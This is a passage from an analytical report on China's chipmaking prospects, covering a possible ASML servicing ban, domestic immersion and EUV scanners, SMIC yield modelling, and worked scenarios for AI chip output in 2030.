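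A servicing ban could follow even if the Act fails. McGuire argues that the Commerce Department can already use General Prohibition 10, which covers dealings in goods connected to an export violation. The department could presume that advanced Chinese fabs hold such goods and require a licence from anyone who services their tools. The Dutch government would presumably object to this too, for the same reason.

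### Whether a servicing ban would work

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that without a servicing ban, the scanners already in China could run indefinitely and undermine every other restriction. They are right that the existing fleet matters more than new purchases, because ending servicing would affect every machine within months, while ending sales would take years to have much effect.

Supporters disagree about how large the effect would be. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the tools would stop working within a year. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says a ban could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. McGuire claims that China likely could not keep operating its DUV machines without ASML, but also makes the milder claim that its advanced capacity would likely degrade. None of them offers a measured failure rate for scanners running without the manufacturer's help.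 A loss of 20% a year would halve the fleet's capacity in about three years, so FDD Action's claim implies decay at least as fast as the worst case in the table.

ChinaTalk gives good reasons to expect slower decay. ASML hires most of its field engineers for China locally, and subcontractors are common in the industry. If ASML left, the fabs could hire those engineers at higher pay. The fabs would lose the specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for certain jobs, and perhaps access to its software and diagnostic data, but routine maintenance could continue.

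Parts are a harder problem than labour. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacement lasers, and unauthorized vendors already copy parts from leaked designs. Fabs could also buy spares in the five to ten months between the law passing and the controls starting. Consumable parts are the easiest to stockpile because a fab knows roughly how many it will use. Lens failures and wafer stage damage are less predictable, and those parts are much harder to copy, so fabs would probably get them mainly from cannibalized machines.

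The closest precedent for losing lithography support is the withdrawal of American toolmakers. Rules that began in October 2022 forced Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to stop servicing advanced Chinese fabs, yet SMIC's 7 nm production has grown since then. Losing that servicing clearly did not disable the fabs within a year. But Chinese firms could replace some American etching and deposition tools with domestic or Japanese ones, and allied engineers stayed to help. Neither would be true of lithography under the MATCH Act, so the precedent is evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence about gradual decline.

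On this evidence, 7 nm lines seem more likely to lose 5% to 10% a year than 20% a year during the first two years, because fabs would give them the best engineers and the scarcest parts. Losses could accelerate later as spare parts ran down. A ban that Washington enforced lightly, or that still let laser suppliers deliver, might have almost no visible effect by 2030.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that a ban under the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in making that argument, and Beijing already wants domestic scanners whatever Washington does, but a ban would change how the fabs behave. While SMIC can buy and maintain ASML machines, it has little commercial reason to risk production on an unproven Chinese one. If it couldn't, it would have to accept early Chinese models and help fix them. If the imported fleet lost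 5% to 10% of its capacity a year, it would still have 66% to 81% at the end of 2030, so Chinese toolmakers would have several years to improve their machines with SMIC's help.

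## When Chinese-made immersion scanners could add capacity

A Chinese company began building immersion scanners in small numbers in 2026, after more than two decades of state-backed attempts. Forecasts of when such machines will be ready for 7 nm production range from before 2030 to 2038, partly because forecasters define readiness differently. A scanner can work in a laboratory years before a fab will use it to make wafers for sale. It can also be useful on a 7 nm line even if it cannot print the finest layers.

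### The companies behind the machines

For most of that time, China's main hope in lithography was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002. In the early 2010s it sold a scanner with a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser but dropped it for lack of interest, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and The Substrate. SMEE designed its immersion model, the SSA800, for 28 nm chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the scanner has never gone into use.

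SMEE seems to have done better with dry scanners, which have no water between the lens and the wafer. It showed two models at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026. According to the 21st Century Business Herald's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026), SMEE said that more than 90% of the machines' key components were Chinese, that the machines ran more than 92% of the time, and that they had processed over ten million wafers for logic and memory fabs. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) describes the machines as advancing into volume production.

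These are the company's own figures, and they concern much coarser machines than a 7 nm line needs for its critical layers. A government contract that SMEE won in December 2025 specified a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm. ASML's best immersion scanners have an overlay error of 2.5 nm.

Work on immersion scanners sped up at Shanghai Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022 and affiliated with SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner and compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from about 2008.

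In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion scanners. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which reportedly planned about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first ones.

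Aishengna was established in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders and registered capital of 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. The name comes from a single anonymous source, who said the company had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Corporate and recruitment records lend some support, as they list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address.

### What the fabs are testing

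The mass production reported in July headlines was of scanners, not chips. A prototype only has to print a pattern with its light source, lens and moving stages. Before a fab uses a scanner to make products, its engineers validate it by running test wafers and measuring speed, overlay and breakdowns. The scanner adds 7 nm capacity only once it can print saleable 7 nm-class wafers month after month at a useful speed.

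Aishengna's machines appear to be in validation at 28 nm. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had delivered its first five systems. But in November, 中财网's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026) gave no validation results and still described about five deliveries as expected for 2026, so the number already in fabs is uncertain. Tom's Hardware noted in August that nobody had disclosed the machines' throughput or overlay, and no fab has since announced a 7 nm wafer made with one.

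Several reports say that the scanner can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7 nm through multipatterning. This is plausible, but it is little help in predicting when 7 nm production could start. ASML's older and newer immersion scanners use the same wavelength and have similar resolution. The newer ones are better for 7 nm work mainly because they align successive exposures more accurately and process more wafers an hour. Figures for alignment accuracy and throughput are missing for the Chinese machine.

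Korean experts expect yield and throughput tests to take two to three years, according to ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report. Counting from August 2026, testing would end between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The experts put initial yields at 10% to 20% and consider 90% necessary for profitable mass production. The state might pay for production at a loss, so the 90% threshold matters less in China than elsewhere.

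The scanners also depend on foreign suppliers. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) says most of the parts are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026. An export ban on the Japanese parts could therefore stop the program's expansion when China needed it most. Even if China replaced those parts, the process would not be fully independent of foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive film that immersion scanners use.

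### Dates drawn from ASML's history

The AI Futures Project estimated when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7 nm production would enter large-scale commercial use. It measured how long ASML or the wider industry had taken to make the same progress, then added that time to a date in China's own development.

Its industry-level method counts from the start of DUV lithography. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion scanners in 2018. Adding those 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The later date comes from matching ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) with SMEE's (2011).

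The product-level method compares individual machines. The AI Futures Project judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype roughly equal to ASML's 2007 technology. ASML took until 2015 to produce the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di.

| Method | Interval in the original history | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1988 to 2018, 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Industry | 1991 to 2018, 27 years | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
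| Product | 2007 to 2015, 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Product | 2007 to 2018, 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |

The midpoints are 2035 and about 2034. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because both methods rely on nearly the same history and three of the four rows end with the same TSMC milestone. The result also depends on the starting point. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Treating Yuliangsheng's prototype as the equivalent of that scanner would be just as reasonable and would give 2039.

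ASML's history could make a forecast for China too pessimistic or too optimistic. The 2018 date partly reflects when TSMC had a 7 nm process ready. SMIC already has one and needs only a substitute for the scanners it runs on, so the 2015 endpoint is the better guide for China. But ASML is the company that succeeded, so looking only at its history makes success seem more certain than it was. Nikon has only about 1% of the immersion market, and SMEE has spent more than 20 years without putting an immersion scanner into production.

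The AI Futures Project treats its dates as starting points and lists reasons to move them. China can steal trade secrets, hire ASML's former engineers and copy solutions that ASML had to discover. It can also dismantle imported scanners, which helps more with immersion machines than with EUV, because China owns hundreds of working immersion scanners and no commercial EUV machine. The state is paying for much of the work, and a $48 billion national chip fund explicitly targets lithography. AI could speed up software and simulation, though engineers would still have to test lenses, stages and materials physically.

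Inexperienced suppliers and a shortage of skilled partners among chipmakers could push the date back. ASML developed its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, whose engineers could tell whether the scanner or another step had caused a bad wafer. SMIC has less experience, and its low yields make such faults harder to trace. Export controls on other advanced tools could also limit the production lines available for testing.

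Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use domestic scanners while they could get ASML's. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic one. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that another executive's client had kept an SMEE scanner for a year without getting it to work properly. This reluctance matters somewhat less now, because since the end of 2025 fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Nikkei Asia also reports that SMIC and CXMT have kept trying domestic tools despite significant yield losses.

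If Aishengna's 2026 machines match the NXT:1950i, the July news moves the product-level range only one year earlier, to between 2032 and 2035. The AI Futures Project had already expected Yuliangsheng to offer a commercial scanner similar to that model in 2027, and ASML took about six years to get from the NXT:1950i to the NXT:1980Di.

### Predictions of an earlier date

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more confident. He replied "I think for sure" when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in March 2026 whether China would have fully indigenous DUV by 2030. He thought China might be making on the order of 100 DUV machines a year by then, but called the number "a shot in the dark". If all of them were immersion scanners, output would have to grow by about 70% a year from the 20 planned for 2027.

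Patel's prediction is stricter than the AI Futures Project's in one respect, because full independence would rule out Japanese lenses and stages. It is looser in others, because DUV includes dry KrF scanners, which SMEE says it already makes with mostly Chinese parts, and because Patel did not say that the machines would be printing 7 nm chips on a large scale. If China had dozens of domestic immersion scanners making 28 nm chips in 2030, that would support his prediction without contradicting a forecast of 2033.

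UBS analysts expect China to reach high-volume production of immersion scanners in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Counting from the report's publication in September 2026, that means between late 2028 and late 2031. The forecast is for the number of machines built, not 7 nm output.

UBS assessed Chinese technology using patents for light sources and laser subsystems, and found it comparable to ASML's in about 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. If that comparison also held for whole immersion scanners, China would need until 2037 to repeat ASML's progress from 2004 to the NXT:1980Di. UBS's two-to-five-year forecast could therefore be right even if a machine that handles the hardest 7 nm layers takes much longer.

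The AI Futures Project quotes an article in which prominent Chinese academics and executives, including executives from Naura and the memory maker YMTC, proposed goals for China's five-year plan to 2030. They suggested a self-controlled 28 nm production system, stable production at 14 nm, and trial operation of a 7 nm line with only domestic equipment. They had good reason to ask for ambitious targets but proposed only a trial line at 7 nm, so large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese scanners looks unlikely before 2030 and more plausible in the early 2030s.

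### What 25 machines could add

If Aishengna meets its plan, Chinese fabs will have 25 of its scanners at the start of 2028. The next table shows how many 7 nm wafers those machines could support, assuming, as before, that an ASML scanner exposes 275 wafers an hour and spends 80% of its time exposing. The lower rows cover the case in which eight of the machines go to advanced logic, since Hua Hong and CXMT are also due to receive some.

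| Machines on 7 nm logic | Immersion passes per wafer | Wafer starts a month at ASML's speed | Wafer starts a month at half that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 25 | 100 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 40 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 100 | 13,000 | 6,000 |

The capacity in the top row would more than double the 80,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2027, but only if brand-new machines matched ASML's and all of them went to 7 nm logic. The bottom right of the table, 6,000 to 16,000 wafers, is a more realistic guide to 2028, though even that range depends on testing being finished and the machines breaking down no more often than ASML's. If the machines spent only half their time exposing wafers, the half-speed figures would fall by more than a third.

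Chinese scanners could raise 7 nm output even if they can't print the finest features. Suppose ten of a wafer's 40 immersion passes are undemanding, and Chinese machines take them over. The ASML scanners then do only 30 passes per wafer, so each can support 5,400 wafers a month instead of 4,000. A line with 15 ASML scanners would grow from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month if it added about ten Chinese machines, each half as fast as an ASML scanner. The fab would still have to align layers printed through different lenses, which distort the image in slightly different ways, and any extra misalignment would reduce yield.

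Fabs could avoid that problem by keeping the Chinese scanners on separate lines. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* suggests the scanners might suit memory and support chips before processors. Twenty Chinese scanners running at half the speed of ASML's could take over the 28 nm work of ten ASML scanners, freeing those ten to support 16,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. This is probably the quickest way for domestic lithography to increase AI chip production, and it could begin years before the AI Futures Project's milestone.

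China already owns more immersion scanners than its 7 nm lines use, so another 25 would add little capacity unless a cutoff such as the one in the MATCH Act stopped ASML from selling and servicing its machines. If a servicing ban reduced China's imported scanner capacity by 5% to 10% a year, a fleet of 135 scanners would lose the equivalent of 7 to 14 machines in the first year. The scanners Aishengna plans to make in 2027 would replace about ten of the imported machines if they ran at half the speed. A larger fleet would lose more capacity, and a ban that also stopped Japanese parts would leave China with fewer replacements.

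### Etching, deposition and measurement

Tom's Hardware cites figures from China's semiconductor industry association that put the domestic share of equipment purchases in 2025 above 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for measurement and 18% for lithography. Most of the lithography share consists of machines for older chips and packaging.

The association puts the domestic share of all equipment at 35%, while a research note cited by 中财网 puts it at only 13.6% of a $49.3 billion market. The second figure looks too low. It amounts to $6.7 billion, and Naura and ACM Research alone had combined revenue of about $6 billion, which would leave only $0.7 billion for every other Chinese toolmaker, including AMEC, one of the largest. The two estimates may define the market differently.

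Etching and deposition are less likely than lithography to stop an expansion, though domestic tools still reduce SMIC's yield somewhat. Measurement could slow the new scanners in particular, since engineers have to measure an overlay error before they can correct it.

### The EUV prototype

China also has a prototype EUV machine, completed in Shenzhen in early 2025. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. One obstacle is the power of the light source. Tom's Hardware reports that a team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so even a machine that prints good patterns could be too slow for mass production.

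Most forecasters expect no useful output from Chinese EUV before 2030. The AI Futures Project forecasts commercial production at 5 nm in 2037 to 2039 by one method and 2038 to 2044 by another. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. Patel expects working machines by 2030, but not many. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that China could demonstrate a single machine but is unlikely to have one fit for high-volume manufacturing in the next ten years. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use its EUV scanners for commercial production until about 2019.

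## How fast yields can improve

SMIC could make more AI chips without buying another scanner if more of the dies on each wafer worked. Raising yield from 20% to 60% triples the number of working dies from the same machines. How quickly yields can improve depends on the size of the dies, how fast SMIC finds and fixes defects, and how often it moves to a new process.

### Defects and die size

A die fails if a stray particle, a broken wire or another fatal flaw lands on it. Suppose flaws fall at random across the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, which engineers call the defect density. A die of area A then catches D × A flaws on average. To find the chance that it catches none, imagine dividing the die into n tiny squares, each with a chance of D × A ÷ n of containing a flaw. The chance that all n squares are clean is (1 − D × A ÷ n)ⁿ. As the squares get smaller, this approaches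 the yield formula:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Epoch AI uses Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² (1.37 cm²) phone processor, as an example. At an assumed yield of 70%, the defect density is −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 per cm². The table applies this density to larger dies and adds two processes with lower defect densities.

| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 800 mm² |
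|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 81% | 55% | 37% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 67% | 51% | 45% |

Yield depends only on D multiplied by A, so halving the die area raises yield as much as halving the defect density. A designer who replaces an 800 mm² die with two 400 mm² dies raises the yield from 12% to 35% at once. A fab that kept the large die would have to cut its defect density from 0.26 to 0.13 to get the same yield, which could take years.

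The benefit depends on testing the dies before packaging them. If Huawei paired untested 400 mm² dies, both would work in only 12% of cases (35% × 35%), which is no better than the single large die. Testing lets it discard bad dies before pairing, so each flaw wastes 400 mm² of silicon rather than 800 mm².

Huawei's move from 665 mm² to 400 mm² dies shows how much smaller dies can help. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer holds about 14 good 910C dies or 50 good 950 dies. Each 950 die has less computing power, but the wafer still provides about 12.6 H100-equivalents, compared with 5.7 for a wafer of 910C dies. To match that with the older die, SMIC would have to cut its defect density to 0.14 per cm². The advantage shrinks as defect density falls, and at 0.10 the smaller die provides only about 45% more computing power per wafer.

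### Why actual yields differ from the formula

Defects tend to cluster. A scratch may ruin several neighbouring dies and leave the rest of the wafer untouched, so more dies work than if the same number of defects were spread evenly. A common correction is Y = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. If α is 2 and the phone die still yields 70%, the yield is 41% at 400 mm² and 22% at 800 mm². Extrapolating from a phone die with the simple formula can therefore underestimate the yield of large dies.

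Designers can also raise the usable yield by allowing for faulty cores. An accelerator die contains many identical cores, so its maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the die as a lower grade. Suppose the cores cover 60% of a 400 mm² die and the product can work with one switched off. The die is then usable if it has no defects, or a single defect that falls in a core. At 0.26 defects per cm², that raises the usable yield from 35% to 57%. Two accurate yield reports on the same wafers could differ by this much if only one counted the lower-grade dies.

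The formula overestimates yield because it leaves out other losses. A misaligned exposure can ruin every die on a wafer, regardless of die size, and a die with no defects can still run too slowly or use too much power to be sold.

### How a fab learns

Engineers raise yields by running a batch of wafers, testing the dies, tracing the failures to particular steps, and changing those steps for the next batch. More wafers give them more failures to study. The cycle time, from starting a wafer to finishing it, determines how long they wait to see whether a change worked.

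JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend 910C takes eight months to make. About six of those are spent finishing the chip and two on packaging and module assembly, according to a Tom's Hardware article republished by 3DTested. Tom's Hardware's three-month figure for TSMC seems to cover only the wafer's time in the fab, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the six months than with the full eight.

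At six months per round, SMIC could complete eight successive rounds of changes between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, while a fab with a three-month cycle could complete 16. If each round removed a tenth of the remaining defects, SMIC would go from 0.26 defects per cm² to 0.11, and the faster fab would go from the same starting point to 0.05. SMIC's actual disadvantage is smaller because fabs try many changes in parallel and inspect wafers during production, though some flaws only show up when engineers test a finished die.

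SMIC can learn from many wafers because it makes tens of millions of phone processors a year, and many of the flaws found on those wafers would also ruin an Ascend die. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that SMIC's best engineers were working on yields and that SMIC would very likely exceed their conservative forecasts. But heavy demand can slow this work, and may have done so when SMIC held back engineering wafers in the third quarter of 2026.

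Other fabs may benefit from SMIC's experience. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Hua Hong will still have to adjust the processes to its own machines, so its yields will probably start below SMIC's.

### Published yield figures

Most published yields come from unnamed sources, and several aren't tied to a specific chip. The figure of 20% appears repeatedly. Tom's Hardware discussed it for the Ascend 910B, made on SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, but doubted that yields were that low, since production would then make no financial sense. TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) relayed a Reuters report of 20% for the 910C. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) gave 20% for "fully functional" 7 nm chips,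 according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported 20% yields for two Cambricon chips, the 590 and the 690. TrendForce estimates that the 590 uses N+2 and described the 690 as still being tested, so the 690's yield may come from trial batches. The reports agree, but some may be repeating the same original claim.

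The main evidence of improvement is a Financial Times report from February 2025. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the report said that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year, that the Ascend line had become profitable, and that Huawei was aiming for a 60% yield. The passage quoted by Wccftech attributes the yield figures to two people with knowledge of the matter. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, identify the chip as the 910C and the process as N+2.

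The 40% figure may not be SMIC's yield. Many 910Cs contained dies made by TSMC, which could have raised the product line's average. The figure might also include packaging losses. If 75% of packages survived, as CSIS's sources said, an overall yield of 40% would mean that 53% of the dies worked. Counting lower-grade dies as usable could even explain the gap between 20% and 40%. Under the same assumption about spare cores as before, a process that makes 20% of its 665 mm² dies without defects would make 39% of them usable.

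Morgan Stanley's forecasts are also hard to interpret. Zafar, citing a snippet on social media, describes a 2025 forecast that the 910B's yield would rise from 30% in 2025 to 70% by 2027. Index.vn reports a later forecast of about 50% without specifying the chip or process or giving a clear date, and the accompanying capacity figures cover everything at 12 nm and below. A 50% yield on the 665 mm² die would imply a defect density of 0.10 per cm², at which a 400 mm² die would yield 66%. If the forecast instead refers to a 400 mm² die, the implied density is 0.17 per cm².

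Yield figures for a SMIC "5 nm" process are even less reliable. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) cites unnamed sources who put the yield at a third of TSMC's, and a press report reposted on SemiWiki gave an expected yield of about 30%. The same unnamed sources said Huawei would use the process for the 910C, but Tsai and Li place that chip on N+2. TechInsights found that even N+3 is well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

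A claim that SMIC's 7 nm yield has reached 92% also circulates online, with no chip named and no traceable source. A 92% yield on dies the size of the Kirin 9020 would imply a 78% yield on 400 mm² dies, and Huawei would then have had much less reason to shrink the Ascend.

| Yield | Chip and process | Origin | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ascend 910B and 910C, N+2 | Press reports | 0.24 |
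| Nearly 40% in early 2025 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Financial Times, two unnamed people | 0.14 |
| 20% | SMIC 7 nm, fully functional chips | CSIS | Die size not stated |
| 20% | Cambricon 590 (N+2) and 690 | Bloomberg | Die size not stated |
| 30% in 2025, 70% by 2027 | Ascend 910B | Morgan Stanley forecast | 0.18, then 0.05 |
| About 50% | Not stated | Morgan Stanley forecast | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| 23% in 2026, 75% in 2035 | SMIC, chip not stated | Goldman Sachs forecast | Die size not stated |
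| About 30%, or a third of TSMC's | SMIC "5 nm" | Unnamed sources | Die size not stated |
| 92% | SMIC 7 nm, chip not stated | None traceable | Die size not stated |

Differences in die size explain some apparent contradictions between yield claims. SemiAnalysis called N+2's yields good when the process first appeared in a phone, and rejected claims of 10%. Patel and colleagues, from the same firm, later called SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor, citing the size of Ascend dies as one reason. At 0.26 defects per cm², the same process would yield 70% for phone chips and 18% for the 910C. That density is close to the 0.24 implied by the reports of 20% yields, so Epoch AI's example is reasonable, if perhaps pessimistic.

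### How fast the forecasts assume SMIC will learn

The forecasts differ more on how fast yields will improve than on current yields. If the Financial Times figures describe SMIC's dies, its defect density fell by 43% in a year. Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast implies a fall of 46% a year, while Goldman's implies about 17% a year if die size stays constant. The next table shows the yield of a 400 mm² die if defect density falls at different rates from 0.26 defects per cm² at the end of 2026.

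| Annual fall in defect density | Yield at end 2028 | Yield at end 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 51% |
| 17% (Goldman Sachs) | 49% | 61% |
| 30% | 60% | 78% |
| 45% (close to Morgan Stanley, 2025) | 73% | 91% |

The last row is unlikely to hold for four years, because engineers usually fix the most damaging problems first and each later gain takes more work. A yield of 50% to 60% by 2030 needs only slow, steady progress and looks achievable for a die the size of the Ascend 950's. Reaching about 80% would require SMIC, despite its long cycle time, to learn almost twice as fast as Goldman expects. All these figures assume that SMIC keeps improving a single process, but it plans to introduce at least one more by 2030.

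### What the Kirin 9030 shows about N+3

The Ascend 950 uses N+3, but the published yields where the chip and process are identified are for N+2. Teardowns of the Kirin 9030, Huawei's first N+3 phone processor, show what SMIC gained by moving from N+2 to N+3 and what made the process harder to run.

Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 reduces the height of the basic circuit cells and the spacing of the transistor gates by 9.5% each, so the same logic takes about 18% less area. Huawei used the saved space for more processor cores and larger memory caches. The Kirin 9030 is therefore about as large as its predecessor, so the denser process did not improve its yield.

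The wires in the lowest layer repeat every 32.5 nm, 19% more tightly than on N+2. SMIC appears to print them with quadruple patterning, which grows finer lines along the edges of coarse ones and then repeats the step. Errors in the first round carry over into the final wires, whose widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm. The next two layers need only double patterning, but the upper one is at the limit of what double patterning can print. TSMC's N6 has a similar density but needs no quadruple patterning for its wiring.

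According to Tom's Hardware, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected this tight wiring to cause significant yield problems for N+3. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* later reconstructed the process's full set of lithography masks. A mask set shows how many patterning steps a process needs, but not how many defects each step causes. Ahmad and Wagner also found that two of the chip's three types of core could not sustain their rated top speeds because of heat, power or stability limits. This suggests that some defect-free N+3 dies could still be unsaleable because they run too slowly or use too much power.

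N+3 can have more defects than N+2 and still be worth using. A circuit that occupies 400 mm² on N+3 would need about 488 mm² on N+2. At 0.26 defects per cm², an N+2 wafer would hold about 32 good dies of that size. An N+3 wafer would hold more good dies unless its defect density exceeded 0.37 per cm², over 40% higher than N+2's. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR within months of the first N+3 phone, so it evidently thought the yield was tolerable, but it may have had few alternatives.

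### N+4 and the cost of starting again

SMIC has not published a design for N+4. Ahmad and Wagner worked out a likely version with 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, 22% more than N+3 and in line with Epoch AI's estimate of about 20%. This would probably require quadruple patterning on two more wiring layers. SMIC could avoid it on one of them by spacing the wires more widely, but that would make circuits harder to connect. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible by itself, but that together they make N+4 harder than N+3, with longer development, higher costs and less margin for error.

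A new process also sets back some of the learning. Engineers keep what they know about the machines and the unchanged layers, but each altered layer can fail in new ways. Suppose SMIC gets N+3 down to 0.15 defects per cm² before the Ascend 970 moves to N+4 in late 2028. The same logic would shrink from 400 mm² to about 330 mm², so N+4 would produce more good dies per wafer than N+3 as long as its defect density stayed below about 0.25. If the extra patterning took a fifth more scanner time and scanners were limiting output, the threshold would be 0.19. With a six-month cycle, SMIC would have about four rounds of learning on N+4 products before the end of 2030. Keeping the Ascend 960 on N+3 in 2027 delays the setback and gives N+3 longer to mature.

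Huawei is also trying to increase density by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It launched a phone processor with this design, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026). TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that Huawei's stacked 2026 Kirin covers 62.5% of its predecessor's area. If both layers fill that area, however, the chip contains 25% more silicon than its predecessor.

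TechSoda also reports that Huawei prefers to bond whole wafers face to face, so it cannot discard bad dies before bonding. At 0.26 defects per cm², about 63% of the stacked phone chips would work, compared with 69% of the flat ones, before counting any bonding failures. Counting both wafers in each stack, Huawei would get about a quarter fewer good chips per wafer.

The penalty would be much greater for Ascend chips, which Epoch AI expects to use LogicFolding from 2030. Two stacked 400 mm² layers would both work only 12% of the time at 0.26 defects per cm², and 45% of the time at 0.10. Huawei could avoid this by bonding only dies that have passed testing. An expert quoted by TechSoda says that export controls strictly limit the machines for that method, but Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. China accounted for 45% of sales at Besi, the leading supplier, in the fourth quarter of 2025, up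 from about 27% in the first half of the year. This suggests that Chinese firms can still buy the machines.

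## Chip output in 2030 under different assumptions

The four cases below use the output formula to convert assumptions about scanners, wafers and yields into the number of AI chips produced in 2030. They are worked arithmetic, not forecasts. Each case assumes 400 mm² logic dies, the size of the Ascend 950's, with 143 on each wafer. Two good dies make a package that counts as half an H100, so each good die counts as a quarter of an H100-equivalent. The totals cover AI chips from all Chinese designers, not just Huawei.

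### Four cases

The shrinking-fleet case assumes that a servicing ban takes effect and SMIC adds no capacity. Capacity falls about 10% a year, from the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected at the end of 2026 to about 40,000 in 2030. Yield stays at 35%, based on 0.26 defects per cm² and a 400 mm² die, and 70% of the wafers go to phone processors and other chips.

In the steady case, SMIC's capacity reaches the 80,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2027 and stays there. Half of its AI dies work, which matches the 50% yield that Goldman Sachs expects SMIC to reach in 2030, according to the South Korean news service Edaily.

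In the expansion case, ASML keeps selling and servicing scanners, and Chinese-made machines take over some of the easier layers. Capacity reaches 150,000 wafers a month, and defects fall to 0.15 per cm², which gives a yield of 55%. The target case assumes that capacity reaches the reported official goal of 500,000 wafers a month and that yield reaches 67%, which requires 0.10 defects per cm².

| Case | Wafers a month | Utilization | Share for AI | Yield | Good dies a year | H100-equivalents a year |
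|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking fleet | 40,000 | 80% | 30% | 35% | 5.8 million | 1.4 million |
| Steady | 80,000 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 31 million | 7.7 million |
| Expansion | 150,000 | 90% | 50% | 55% | 64 million | 15.9 million |
| Target | 500,000 | 90% | 50% | 67% | 259 million | 64.7 million |

In the steady case, SMIC processes 864,000 wafers a year and uses 432,000 of them for AI chips. Those 432,000 wafers hold 61.8 million dies, of which 30.9 million work.

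The table leaves out packaging failures and the possible gains from SMIC's N+4 process, which would nearly cancel out. If a fifth of packages fail and N+4 gives each die about 20% more computing power, each total falls by only 4%. However, a company losing scanners might never introduce N+4, and packaging losses alone would reduce the shrinking-fleet total to 1.2 million.

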